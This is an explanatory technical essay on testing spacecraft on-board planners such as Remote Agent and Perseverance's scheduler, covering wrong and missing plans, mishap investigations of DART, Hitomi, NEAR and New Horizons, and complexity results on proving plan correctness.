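# Testing on-board planners that run without human review: how a wrong plan or a missing plan can endanger a spacecraft

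## What an on-board planner does, and how a wrong or missing plan causes harm

An on-board planner is a program that turns a list of goals and a description of the spacecraft's current condition into a timed set of activities. The spacecraft carries these out before anyone on Earth has looked at them. NASA first gave such a program control of a spacecraft in May 1999, when Remote Agent ran parts of the probe Deep Space 1 for several days. A science agent planned observations on the satellite Earth Observing One from 2003 to 2017, and the rover Perseverance has scheduled its own activities on Mars since October 2023.

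An on-board planner can endanger a spacecraft by producing a plan that makes it do something it should not, or by failing to produce a plan in time. Engineers have to judge both dangers before flight, without the usual safeguard of a person reading the commands before they are sent up.

### Planning on the ground, and why some missions move it

On most missions, people write the plan. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes how, at the time, a large, skilled operations team wrote long, time-ordered sequences of commands designed to satisfy every known operational constraint. Engineers write these constraints down as flight rules, such as a ban on taking pictures while the engine is firing. *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998) puts the ground crew of a mission like the Saturn orbiter Cassini at 100 to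 300 people. Human review guards against bad plans, but it can fail. The same paper notes that the small crew operating Sojourner, the rover that landed on Mars in 1997, became so tired during two months of work that they made commanding errors.

Checking a plan on the ground works whether a person or a program wrote it. In December 2025, Perseverance made two drives along routes that a generative AI model had planned on Earth, in what NASA (2026) described as demonstrations. R&D World reported that, before transmission, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) ran every route through a simulated rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. An on-board planner produces its plan too late for anyone to check it this way.

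Some missions cannot wait for people on Earth to review a plan. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to long signal delays and limited bandwidth, combined with changing surroundings or a short mission. It uses the example of an imagined spacecraft at Neptune, where a radio signal takes about four hours to reach Earth. If a plume erupts on the moon Triton during a short flyby, the spacecraft will be long past it before new commands can arrive. Contact can also be lost entirely when it is most needed. Muscettola and colleagues pointed out that Cassini had to enter orbit around Saturn without human help because the planet would block the view of Earth.

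On Mars, on-board planning is useful because nobody can say in advance exactly how long a rover's activities will take. According to Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, Perseverance's activities ran at times fixed beforehand by the ground team until 5 October 2023. A fixed timetable has to allow for the slow case, so the rover waits whenever an activity finishes early. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020), written before the landing, predicted that on-board planning would let the scientists assume less cautious durations and so fit in more activities. Chien and colleagues report that idle time has dropped significantly since the change.

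### One planning cycle of Remote Agent

Remote Agent consisted of four programs. The planner made the plans, and the executive carried them out, monitored the results and requested a new plan when it needed one. A mission manager held the long list of goals, and a diagnosis program named Livingstone inferred each component's condition from commands and sensor readings.

A Remote Agent plan is a set of parallel timelines, one for each thing that changes, such as the direction the spacecraft points, the camera's mode or the power in use. Each timeline contains tokens. A token is a stretch of time with one value, such as "pointing at this asteroid" or "turning from here to there", and can represent either a state or an activity. The domain model, which is the planner's written description of the spacecraft, lists the kinds of token and the constraints among them.

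Muscettola and colleagues reproduce the model's entry for taking a picture. The camera must be idle immediately before and after. Throughout the picture, the spacecraft must point steadily in the right direction, and the camera must be healthy and ready. The power timeline must include the extra load for exactly as long as the picture takes. The entry doesn't list the steps for photographing an asteroid. The planner works them out by placing the picture, adding the steady pointing it requires, and then adding a turn if the spacecraft would otherwise be facing somewhere else.

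*Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes the planning cycle. On a start command, the executive puts the spacecraft into an idle state that it can safely hold indefinitely, and requests a plan. The request includes the current state and the plan's start time, which is the current time plus the time allowed for planning, typically one to four hours. The mission manager selects the goals that fall between that start time and the next waypoint, which marks the end of the planning period. It combines these goals with the initial state and passes the resulting problem to the planner.

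The planner then searches for a plan by repairing flaws in the unfinished one, such as a goal that has no place yet. After each repair, it works out what the change implies for the times and values of everything else. If a contradiction results, it undoes its latest choice and tries another, which is called chronological backtracking. It uses rules of thumb to choose the order in which it tries options. The on-board navigation program supplies requests for pictures and thrust, and the attitude control program supplies the length of each turn. Muscettola and colleagues reported plans of up to 156 tokens and 186 timing constraints. Finding one took a search tree of 649 nodes, about a third of which lay off the path to the solution. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) reported in *Remote Agent Experiment* that a plan took 50 to 90 minutes on the 20-megahertz flight computer.

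Many start and end times in the finished plan are ranges. The executive chooses the exact times within those ranges, breaks each activity down into commands and checks that the commands took effect. If all goes well, it requests the next plan, which begins where the current one ends.

If a component fails, the executive first tries repairs that would let the plan continue, such as sending the command again, resetting the device or switching to a backup. If none works, it discards the rest of the plan, returns to an idle state and requests a new plan that starts from the spacecraft's current condition. Nayak and colleagues describe a scenario the team wrote to test this, in which a simulated fault left the camera's power switch stuck on. The executive could not switch the camera off as planned, so the planner had to produce a second plan for the remaining goals with the camera still running.

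Remote Agent could also run with less autonomy. Bernard and colleagues list six levels, from single commands sent by the ground up to planning and execution on board, and the team intended to start with a plan made on Earth before letting the software make its own. Perseverance's planner replans far more often. JPL (2025) lists the triggers for a new schedule, which include the rover waking up, an activity failing, and an activity ending earlier or later than expected by more than a set amount.

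### Where wrong plans come from

Smith and colleagues call a plan correct if it commands the spacecraft in a way that agrees with the accepted requirements. They say every plan will be correct if the planner enforces the domain model and the model entails the requirements, so that no plan it allows can break one. They add that somebody must check the requirements too, since an incomplete list will let a bad plan through. A wrong plan is one that breaks what the spacecraft actually requires, whether or not the planner's model allows it.

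A wrong plan most likely comes from an error in the model. People write the model by hand from what spacecraft engineers tell them, and if they leave out a constraint or enter a wrong number, the planner can't detect the mistake because it relies only on the model. Bernard and colleagues had the most difficulty with unexpected interactions between parts of the model that relied on different, unstated assumptions. For example, suppose one engineer includes the time the spacecraft needs to stop shaking in the duration of a turn, and another engineer writes the camera's entry on that assumption. If someone later shortens the turn to exclude that time, each entry still looks right by itself, but the planner could schedule a picture while the spacecraft is still shaking.

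A bug in the search engine can cause the planner to produce a plan that violates the model. Fewer than a tenth of the problem reports on Remote Agent's planner concerned the engine, according to Bernard and colleagues. This is consistent with how such software is developed, because the engine can be reused across missions while every spacecraft needs a new model. But a bug in a reused engine carries over to the next mission, where it can cause wrong plans even if the new spacecraft's model has no errors.

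The planner can also start from a wrong estimate of the spacecraft's state. Spacecraft carry few sensors because sensors add weight, and Muscettola and colleagues remark that the sensors are often less reliable than the hardware they measure. Livingstone could report only the most likely state. If it reports a valve as closed when the valve has stuck open, the planner will produce a plan that would be sound only if the valve were closed. The effect is much the same if the attitude control software gives the planner the wrong duration for a turn.

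The starting state given to the planner can also become wrong during the search. In normal operation, the executive keeps running the old plan while the planner works on the next one, so the initial state in the request is a forecast for an hour or more ahead. The ranges in the plan allow for small deviations but not for a device failure, so the design had the executive track changes to the planner's assumptions during planning.

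The harm a wrong plan causes depends on which rule it breaks. It may drain the battery, or hold a heat-sensitive instrument towards the Sun for too long. Bernard and colleagues argued that these dangers were not new in kind, because attitude control and fault protection (the software that reacts to breakdowns) also command a spacecraft from its current state with no operator in between. The comparison is fair about the lack of human review, but less convincing about the commands themselves. Conventional fault protection mostly triggers responses that engineers have written in advance, while a planner puts together sequences that nobody has seen. Nayak and colleagues acknowledged that people saw this ability to produce untested sequences as a risk of Remote Agent.

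### Where missing plans come from

A plan is missing when the planner fails to deliver a usable one by the time the spacecraft needs it. The Remote Agent testers called this a convergence failure.

Often the planner produces no plan because its search takes too long. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of choices. Thirty choices with two options each give more than a billion combinations. Smith and colleagues conclude that there will always be inputs for which a plan exists but the planner cannot find it within the time limit. Testing can only show that such inputs are rare. For the scenario that finally flew, the team estimated that the planner would fail at about 0.5 percent of possible start times, or roughly 14 minutes in two days, and wrote contingency procedures for that case.

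In other cases, no valid plan exists. The goals may require more power or time than the spacecraft has, or a fault may have removed the only way to achieve them. Remote Agent could reject low-priority goals, which resolves many of these conflicts, but not those among goals that the plan must include. An outside observer can't easily distinguish an impossible problem from a slow search, and when time runs out, the planner has neither found a plan nor proved that none exists.

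The remaining causes have little to do with planning. The program may crash, hang while it waits for an answer from the navigation software, or get too little of the processor. Remote Agent ran at very low priority and used up to 45 percent of the processor while planning. If more urgent software had left it only half of that, a 90-minute search would have taken about three hours, which would meet a four-hour limit but miss a two-hour one. On Perseverance, the designers gave up some of the search to save computing time. JPL explains that the scheduler does not backtrack once it has placed an activity. An early placement can therefore shut out a later activity that would have fit in a different order.

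How much a missing plan matters depends on where the spacecraft is. When Remote Agent ran, Deep Space 1 was still cruising towards an asteroid it was due to reach in July 1999, and being idle did it no harm. But even during cruise, waiting for a plan could take up time needed for thrusting. Muscettola and colleagues expected that the ion engine, which pushes very gently for months, might have to run more than 92 percent of the time for the spacecraft to reach its targets. That leaves at most 13 hours a week with the engine off, and three four-hour replans would use nearly all of that time.

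A failed plan does far more harm during a comet encounter. If the spacecraft goes into standby, it loses all the encounter's science, according to the same paper, because the comet will be out of sight before a new plan is ready. The spacecraft itself survives. It may also survive a failed plan during orbit insertion, but to no purpose, because the engine has to fire within a fixed window. A spacecraft that stays idle through that window flies past the planet, and no later plan can recover the missed opportunity.

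Mission designers knew this long before they had planners. Bernard and colleagues note that designers traditionally built only critical sequences, such as Cassini's orbit insertion, to continue through a large number of faults, and otherwise let the spacecraft enter a safe mode and wait for help. For fast flybys, Castano and colleagues call for the same "fail-operational" behaviour, meaning that the spacecraft keeps working through a fault. A safe state is a condition the spacecraft can hold for a long time without harm, and whether it has one can change from one day to the next.

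### How guarding against one failure invites the other

An invented example shows how the two failures are connected. A rover's battery starts full, at 500 watt-hours (Wh). It must stay above 300 Wh and will not be recharged before the plan ends. The plan must include a radio pass, which uses 40 Wh. A drive uses 120 Wh, plus 60 Wh to preheat the motors. Sampling a rock uses 90 Wh. The drive has priority over sampling.

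With a correct model, the planner reserves energy for the radio pass, which leaves 460 Wh. It calculates that the drive would leave 280 Wh and rejects it. Sampling fits, and the rover ends with 370 Wh.

Now suppose someone has entered preheating as 30 Wh. The planner calculates that the drive and radio pass together will use 190 Wh, but they actually use 220 Wh. It predicts that the rover will end with 310 Wh and accepts the plan, but the rover ends with 280 Wh. The search worked as designed, and the plan passed every check the planner could apply.

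The natural defence is a margin. Engineers who suspect that the model may contain such errors can tell the planner to keep more charge than the battery really needs. With the preheating error still in the model, different floors give these results:

| Floor set in the planner | Plan delivered | Charge expected at the end | Real charge at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 Wh | Radio pass and drive | 310 Wh | 280 Wh |
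| 330 Wh | Radio pass and sampling | 370 Wh | 370 Wh |
| 400 Wh | Radio pass only | 460 Wh | 460 Wh |
| 465 Wh | None | – | – |

A floor of 330 Wh works well because the extra 30 Wh equals the error. Any one-drive plan with a predicted final charge above 330 Wh will actually end above 300 Wh. The rover loses the drive, but it did not have enough energy to make that drive safely anyway. However, the engineers do not know the size of the error, or they would have corrected it, so they set the floor higher to be cautious. At 400 Wh, the rover misses a sample it could have taken safely. At 465 Wh, even the radio pass breaks the rule, so the planner produces no plan although the battery is full.

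Time margins behave in the same way. Smith and colleagues report that when the Remote Agent team compressed its main scenario from six days to two, the slack between activities disappeared, the planner had to backtrack more, and new convergence failures appeared. Padding every activity in case it runs long also uses up slack.

A floor well below the impossible level can still leave the spacecraft without a plan. Muscettola and colleagues cite research on logic problems which found that a computer can quickly determine whether most of them are solvable, and that the hard ones lie near the border between solvable and unsolvable. If planning problems are similar, a planner will start to run out of time as its margins grow, while valid plans still exist. This is only a tendency, because an added constraint can also speed up a search by ruling out dead ends early.

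The right margin depends on what the spacecraft loses by waiting. A rover parked on level ground can usually go a day without a plan, so its engineers can accept a battery floor that occasionally blocks every plan. An hour before orbit insertion, the same floor could cancel the engine burn. The spacecraft would then fly past the planet, and the battery charge it saved would be of no further use.

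## Mishap reports: spacecraft harmed by their own automatic decisions

In the mishap reports and incident lists consulted, no serious harm is attributed to an on-board planner that generates plans by search. Remote Agent stopped once in flight because of a deadlock in its executive, but its spacecraft, Deep Space 1, was not harmed. This lack of reported harm is weak evidence of safety, since few such planners have flown.

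Automatic decisions simpler than a planner's have harmed other spacecraft, and investigators have examined some of these cases closely. In the four cases below, the software followed rules and command sequences that engineers had written in advance. Like a planner, though, it acted on its own estimate of the spacecraft's condition, without human approval. DART and Hitomi took wrong actions, as a spacecraft with a wrong plan would. NEAR and New Horizons stopped work as a deadline approached, which is the danger of a missing plan.

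### Wrong actions based on a false estimate

NASA launched DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) on 15 April 2005 to demonstrate autonomy by approaching a small satellite named MUBLCOM and manoeuvring around it. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, the spacecraft could not receive commands from the ground.

DART's navigation software kept a running estimate of position and speed and compared it with sensor measurements. If the two differed too much, the software discarded the estimate and started a new one from the measurements of its main GPS receiver. That receiver's velocity reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, which adds up to 108 metres in three minutes if uncorrected. Each restart put this error into the new estimate, which then drifted from the measurements until the software restarted it again, about once every three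 minutes.

A setting called the gain controlled how much the software relied on measurements rather than on its own estimate. Engineers had lowered it shortly before launch, so the measurements could no longer correct the estimate. The investigation board later showed that the original gain would have stopped the cycle.

The false estimates caused the thrusters to fire far too often, which used up manoeuvring gas. They also led DART to miss a checkpoint, an imaginary sphere 6.3 metres in radius and 200 metres behind MUBLCOM, by less than two metres. Entering the sphere would have switched the close-range sensor to measuring distance. Because DART missed the sphere, the sensor supplied only MUBLCOM's direction, so DART steered accurately towards the satellite but could not measure how far away it was.

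DART's collision-avoidance software activated 83 seconds before the impact, but it used the same navigation data. When the two spacecraft collided, DART was approaching at 1.5 metres per second, while its own estimate placed it 130 metres away and retreating.

Ground controllers had noticed the navigation irregularity and then the excessive gas use, but they could do nothing about either. Almost four minutes after the collision, the software made another error. It calculated that the gas was nearly gone, when about 30 percent remained, and began the manoeuvres that ended the mission. The $110 million mission lasted about 11 of its planned 24 hours and met none of its 14 requirements for close-range work. MUBLCOM did not appear to suffer significant damage.

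Simulations before the flight did not reveal the velocity error because the simulated GPS receiver measured velocity perfectly. The real receiver's error was a known bug, but most of the team thought the software ignored the receiver's velocity reading, so nobody corrected the bug or added it to the simulation. In fact, a poorly documented change had made the software use the reading. Under schedule pressure, the team also failed to test the new gain adequately.

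Under the written requirements, navigation had to tolerate velocity errors of up to 2 metres per second, so simulating an error of that size should have exposed the weakness. The board recommended checking simulators as rigorously as flight software. It also wanted engineers to analyse what happens when a component gives degraded readings, because the DART team had concentrated on components that stop working altogether.

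The Japanese X-ray satellite Hitomi broke up on 26 March 2016, five weeks after launch, following a false estimate of its rotation. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), by the Japanese space agency JAXA, reconstructs the events from telemetry and simulations. Hitomi's gyroscopes measured how fast it was turning, with a small error. The software estimated this error by comparing their readings with those of a star tracker, a camera that works out orientation from the stars. After each turn to a new target, the software briefly overestimated the error until star tracker data corrected the estimate.

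On 26 March, the star tracker dropped out before it could correct the estimate, which stuck at 21.7 degrees per hour. The software therefore calculated that the satellite was turning when it was still. To counter the calculated turn, the software used the reaction wheels, which rotate a spacecraft by changing their own speed, and this started the satellite turning.

By the time the star tracker recovered, its reading differed from the software's estimate by more than one degree, and the software was set to reject readings that far off. Hitomi also carried a Sun sensor that could have revealed the problem. The designers had left this sensor out of the check because its reliable field of view was narrower than the range of normal pointing directions, and they did not want false alarms to interrupt observations.

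At this speed, a full turn would have taken more than 16 hours. But the reaction wheels were building up momentum, because the magnetic devices that normally remove it could not work properly with the wrong orientation estimate. After about six hours, the wheels reached their limit, and the software switched to a safe hold, which used thrusters to stop the rotation and turn the spacecraft to face the Sun.

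The thruster settings had been wrong for four weeks. An employee of a support company had copied negative numbers into a tool that required them as positive numbers, so when the software commanded a push in the negative direction, the thrusters pushed in the positive direction. Hitomi spun faster until its solar panels broke off. JAXA calculated that the panels would fail at about 150 degrees per second, roughly 25,000 times Hitomi's rotation rate before the safe hold.

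Ground stations in Spain and Australia received telemetry on three passes after Hitomi began rotating. It showed the wrong orientation and, in daylight, low power, but the team had scheduled those passes only to measure the satellite's distance, and nobody assessed the anomaly. The last pass ended minutes before the safe hold started. Scientific American reported that JAXA spent ¥31 billion (US$286 million) on Hitomi.

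Tests before launch could not have caught the bad thruster settings, because the company calculated them after launch. The company had a simulator that could have checked them, but the operator who asked another to run it did not explain that the new settings needed verification. JAXA did not notice the omission and ordered the upload.

JAXA now wants projects to use settings that they verified before launch, and to test any others on a simulator or something comparable before sending them to the spacecraft. Changing an on-board planner's domain model during the mission carries the same risk as sending untested settings, because the tests before launch apply only to the old model.

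### Stopping at the wrong time

On 20 December 1998, NASA's NEAR (Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous) spacecraft was due to fire its main engine for 15 minutes to catch up with the asteroid Eros. The engine shut down within a fraction of a second. *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999) explains that the software had detected a sideways acceleration above its safety limit of 0.10 metres per second squared. The limit was there to catch uncontrolled thrust, but the acceleration was the normal jolt of the engine starting. A similar jolt appeared in data from the engine's only previous firing, in July 1997, but the team had not recognised its significance.

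The shutdown alone would probably not have delayed the mission. Controllers had already uploaded a backup burn for the next day, and the review board thought NEAR could still have entered orbit around Eros in January 1999. The commands that ran after the shutdown did more harm because they lacked an instruction to return control of the spacecraft's orientation from the thrusters to the reaction wheels. NEAR overshot the direction of the Sun and later tumbled, and its thrusters fired thousands of times, using 29 kilograms of fuel.

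Controllers could not have stepped in, because a radio signal took almost 21 minutes to arrive and they lost contact 37 seconds after the shutdown. By the time they regained it 27 hours later, the on-board software had stabilised the spacecraft. NEAR flew past Eros and returned to it 13 months late, with little or no spare fuel. It then spent a year in orbit there (Santo, 2002, *NEAR Spacecraft Flight System Performance*).

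The team had run the burn on two simulators. One was software only and did not reproduce the on-board rules for responding to faults. The other contained copies of the flight processors and could have revealed the missing command, but the team used it only to simulate a successful burn. When engineers simulated the abort afterwards, the harmful effect appeared every time. The second simulator was difficult to use, and people often ignored its strange results because most were caused by the simulator itself.

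Hoffman and colleagues recommended simulating failed burns as well as successful ones, and reviewing and testing stored parameters as carefully as code. But 128 simulations did not reproduce everything that happened. The simulated spacecraft recovered much faster than the real one unless the investigators introduced another fault, and the 17 software errors they found did not fully explain the difference. A successful abort test on this simulator would have shown that the missing command was back in place, but would have been weaker evidence that NEAR could recover quickly in flight.

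New Horizons, another NASA spacecraft, stopped its observations on 4 July 2015, ten days before its flyby of Pluto. Project manager Glen Fountain explained that the main computer was overloaded because it was compressing old data while storing the commands for the flyby (Lakdawalla, 2015, *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*). The spacecraft switched to its backup computer, entered safe mode and radioed Earth.

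Here the on-board system had detected a real problem. NASA attributed the overload to a timing flaw in the commands from the ground and found no hardware or software fault. Controllers had time to intervene, even though a round-trip signal took nine hours. Observations resumed on 7 July, after the mission had lost 30 of the 496 planned between 4 July and the end of the close approach, though none of the 30 was essential.

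New Horizons would have no time to wait for help during the closest approach, so the team had planned a different response for the flyby. If the computer failed then, it would restart and rejoin the planned sequence in about seven minutes. The team had also scheduled the most important observations twice, with enough time between them for a restart. NASA made no recommendations about testing in its statement, but said that the team planned no similar operations for the rest of the encounter.

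### Where the failures began

Three of the four failures began with a false state or a wrong parameter: DART's velocity reading, Hitomi's estimate of its gyroscope error and NEAR's acceleration limit. In the fourth, New Horizons received badly timed commands. According to NASA's *Significant Incidents In Uncrewed Missions*, the 1999 loss of Mars Polar Lander also began with a false state. Its software interpreted vibrations from the opening landing legs as touchdown and shut down the engine too high above the ground.

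A better search would not protect a planner from such inputs. But faulty logic is probably more common than these few cases suggest. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* examined 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, mostly in aerospace. The error was in the code or its logic in 58 percent of them, in stored data in 16 percent, in sensor input in 15 percent and in commands in 11 percent. These categories can overlap. DART's failure, for example, could count as a bad sensor reading or as code that should have tolerated one.

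Prokop also found that the software produced wrong output in 85 percent of the incidents and stopped or lagged badly in the rest. This does not necessarily mean that wrong plans are more dangerous than missing ones, because many stoppages may never become serious enough to appear in a list of incidents. A stopped program is easier to detect, and engineers can build in a timer that triggers a backup when the program stops responding.

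Hitomi's slow rotation was reducing its power supply, a problem that people might have corrected, but when the spacecraft entered its safe state, its thrusters caused it to break up within about half an hour. NEAR was harmed on its way into safe mode. In both cases, the fallback depended on settings or commands that nobody had tested in the situation where the spacecraft needed them. DART's last defence failed because it relied on the same false data as the navigation it was meant to guard against, so an independent monitor might have helped.

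These cases matter for planners because a spacecraft usually enters a safe state when it has no plan. A test that ends when the planner reports failure does not check that response. After the incident study, NASA called for more testing under abnormal conditions with real hardware, and for less confidence in rebooting. A restart can clear an overload like the one on New Horizons, but it would not have corrected the sign errors in Hitomi's thruster settings.

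### What mishap reports cannot show

A mishap report can establish that a particular failure is possible, and sometimes which test would have caught it. But investigators know where to look because the failure has already happened. Before launch, NEAR's acceleration limit was one of many settings, and nothing marked it as the dangerous one. Prokop judged that 16 percent of the incidents in the study arose from things nobody could reasonably have known beforehand.

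The published record of failures is also incomplete. Prokop's list omits NEAR, since its only entry for 1998 is a Delta III rocket. Nancy Leveson of MIT found that several spacecraft accident reports implicated the software without investigating its development. NASA initially withheld the full DART report because of export controls, although NASA Watch later noted that a report was available online.

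These four failures do not give a failure rate. They are known because they went wrong, and there is no matching count of automatic decisions that went right. Records of safe modes allow a partial comparison. Discover's *New Horizons Spacecraft Temporarily Loses Communication With Earth* counted nine safe modes during that spacecraft's flight of more than 3,000 days. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019) describe a database of 240 safe mode entries by 21 interplanetary spacecraft. A spacecraft can be lost only once, so at most 21 of those entries, or about 9 percent, ended in a loss, and the true share may be much lower. This is still not a failure rate for automatic decisions in general, because the database leaves out routine decisions that never triggered a safe mode.

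## What can be proved about a planner before it is tested

A proof starts from the planner's design and covers every plan it could produce, including those nobody thinks to test. Engineers can prove that a suitably designed planner will always finish, but they have no general way to prove that its plans will be correct.

### The argument for correct plans

The conditions that Smith and colleagues set for correct plans amount to the outline of a proof:

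1. The requirements are complete and accurate.
2. The domain model entails the requirements, so any plan that obeys the model meets them.
3. The search engine enforces the model.
4. Therefore every plan it delivers is correct.

The argument also depends on the planner receiving an accurate description of the spacecraft's state, which the software on DART and Hitomi did not have.

Nobody can prove mathematically that the requirements are right. The Remote Agent team wrote a small set of them in first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "for every picture there is a period of steady pointing". Spacecraft engineers then checked English translations of the formulas. An engineer might approve an English sentence that doesn't match its formula, and the check doesn't cover requirements that no one wrote down.

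It is easier to check whether the engine enforces the model, at least for one plan at a time. Each constraint in the Remote Agent model required any plan containing a token A to also contain a token B that stands in a certain time relation to A. The team's checking program turned these constraints into logic and applied them to finished plans. Even in a plan of 156 tokens, a computer can check a constraint between two tokens almost instantly, because there are at most about 24,000 pairs. A clean result for one plan proves nothing about the next, but the check will reveal an engine bug in any checked plan where the bug has broken a constraint.

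Proving entailment is the difficult step because the proof must cover every plan the model allows, for every set of goals and every starting state. Some requirements are still easy to prove. For example, if the model requires the engine to be off throughout every picture, then no plan can take pictures while the engine is firing. It is much harder to prove that the battery will stay above 300 watt-hours, because the charge depends on all the activities in a plan and on their order.

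Smith and colleagues thought that a proof might be possible for some requirements, but that entailment was "almost certainly undecidable in general". A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every case correctly, however long it runs. They did not prove this, but the theory of planning largely supports their judgement.

### Why entailment is as hard as planning

Suppose engineers want to know whether a model ever allows the battery to fall below 300 watt-hours. They can make that the goal and check whether any plan reaches it. If no plan does, the model entails the requirement that the battery stay at or above 300 watt-hours; otherwise it does not. A program that could decide entailment for every model could therefore also decide whether a plan exists for any given planning problem, a question theorists have studied closely.

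Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, analysed a very simple kind of planning. A state is a list of conditions that are each true or false, such as "camera on". Each action has preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and postconditions, which it makes true or false. The model has no numbers or durations. Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square, with no limit on time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this set, and computer scientists generally assume that the time needed to solve them grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

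Forty conditions give about a trillion possible states, and even the shortest plan may have to pass through a large share of them. A computer can find out whether such a plan exists without storing it. It can try each state as a halfway point, check whether each half is possible, and keep halving. About 40 levels of halving are enough, so it holds only about 40 halfway states in memory, but the search can take very long because it may have to try a vast number of them. Bylander also showed how to translate the steps of any computer with limited memory into planning actions, so a fast program for planning would solve every other problem in PSPACE quickly too.

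The result holds even if every action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions. The problem becomes easier, though still hard, if actions can make conditions true but not false, because a plan then needs no more steps than there are conditions. Spacecraft activities don't fit that restriction because they routinely switch things off.

A planner needs numeric variables to track battery charge and fuel, and Malte Helmert proved in 2002 that planning with numeric variables is undecidable in general. *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable* (Helal and Lakemeyer, 2025) explains the proof. It uses a minimal computer that keeps whole numbers in registers and can only do simple counting and test for zero. A planning problem can imitate this machine by using one numeric variable for each register and true-or-false conditions to record which instruction comes next. Two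 registers are enough to imitate any computer, so a program that could always tell whether a plan exists could also tell whether any given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this.

Gnad, Helmert and colleagues proved in *Planning over Integers* (2023) that no program can always decide whether a plan exists when a problem has two numeric variables and one variable with a finite list of values, even if each action changes only one of the numbers. Helal and Lakemeyer showed that a program can always decide this when the problem has only two numeric variables.

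These proofs require numbers that can grow without limit, but a battery's charge stays between empty and full, and the computer stores it to a fixed number of digits. A given spacecraft therefore has a finite number of states, which a computer could search in principle. But ten resources with a thousand levels each already give 10³⁰ combinations.

According to *FAPE* (2020), a paper on a later planner, Remote Agent's planner used a system called HSTS. HSTS plans with timelines, and how hard timeline planning is depends on how the model treats time. *Complexity of Timeline-Based Planning* (Gigante, Montanari and colleagues, 2017) covers time in whole units. *Undecidability of future timeline-based planning over dense temporal domains* (Bozzelli, Peron and colleagues, 2019) covers continuous time, in which two moments can be arbitrarily close together. *Synthesis of timeline-based planning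 strategies avoiding determinization* (2025) covers timelines that fix only the order of events.

| Version of timeline planning | Deciding whether a plan exists | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events only, no durations | PSPACE-complete | *Synthesis of timeline-based planning strategies avoiding determinization* |
| Whole units of time, with a latest end time | NEXPTIME-complete | Gigante and colleagues |
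| Whole units of time, no limit on length | EXPSPACE-complete | Gigante and colleagues |
| Continuous time, no "if A, then B" rules | NP-complete | Bozzelli and colleagues |
| Continuous time, with "if A, then B" rules | Undecidable | Bozzelli and colleagues |

NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and EXPSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with exponential memory. Mathematicians have proved that no program can solve every case of a complete problem in either class in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

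Continuous time makes the problem undecidable because any number of tokens can fit into a single second, which lets a timeline store a number of any size, like a register. The proof also needs rules of the form "if A, then B", which is how the Remote Agent team wrote its constraints. The problem becomes decidable if the rules refer only forward in time and mention each further token only once. *Complexity of Timeline-Based Planning over Dense Temporal Domains* (2018) adds that it is EXPSPACE-complete if the rules also never require an exact interval. Remote Agent's entry for taking a picture breaks all three restrictions. It requires the camera to be idle just before the picture, and the extra power load to start and end exactly when the picture does.

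Remote Agent comes closest to the table's second row, because a computer clock advances in fixed steps and each plan ended at the next waypoint. The match is not exact, because Gigante and colleagues analysed plans with fixed times, while Remote Agent's plans contained ranges of times. Its planner also obtained the length of each turn from the attitude control program, so a proof would have to hold for every length that program could return.

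Smith and colleagues were right about planning languages in general. For a single spacecraft with bounded resources and a fixed planning period, entailment is decidable in principle, but the computation could take too long to be useful. Model checking, an automatic search through every state of a model, usually becomes practical only after engineers have simplified the model.

### What this implies for missing plans

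For timeline planning with whole units and a latest end time, no planner can always find an existing plan within a time limit that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. If one could, anyone could decide whether a plan exists by running the planner until the limit, and a proven theorem rules out deciding this so quickly. For Bylander's simpler kind of planning, such a planner would contradict an unproven belief held by nearly all computer scientists.

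A general planner that searches under a practical time limit will therefore miss some plans that exist. Smith and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the exponential size of the search. Allowing more time helps only a little. If each additional two-way choice doubles the work, extending the limit from one hour to four allows only two more choices.

These theorems describe the worst case but not how often it occurs. Bylander accepted rules of thumb as a valid approach when it is enough to solve most problems efficiently. Remote Agent's planner relied on such rules, so its developers needed tests to find out how often the rules failed.

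### A planner designed to finish

Perseverance's planner has little time to search. The rover's processor runs at 133 megahertz and divides its time among about 90 software tasks, so a long search would delay the others.

*Prototyping an Onboard Scheduler for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Rabideau and Benowitz, 2017) describes a planner that reads the rover's current state and then schedules activities one at a time, in order of priority. For each activity, it starts with the times the ground team allows and removes those that would break a constraint, such as the limit on peak power. It also has to fit in any heating the activity needs and keep the rover awake for it. If it finds a valid time, it places the activity and updates its forecast of the battery charge and other resources. Otherwise, it drops the activity for that run of the planner.

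Computer scientists call the planner's method greedy because it never revisits a placement within a cycle. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) states that this makes the planner less complete, meaning it can miss schedules that exist, but greatly reduces the computation.

It also makes the amount of computation predictable. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, give a formula with terms in n, n² and n³, where n is the number of activities, not counting the heating and waking that the planner adds itself. Collected together, the cubic terms come to

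(8 + 128(1 + p)³) n³

where p stands for the number of preheats, the periods of warming before an activity. If p stays the same, going from 20 activities to 40 multiplies this part of the work by eight. In a search that might have to try two options for every activity, the same change would multiply the number of combinations by about a million.

The engineers also kept the quantities in the formula small. Gaines explains that the planner considers only a limited number of activities at once, while others wait in a "hopper" until there is room. It treats temperature as constant within intervals of, for example, 15 minutes.

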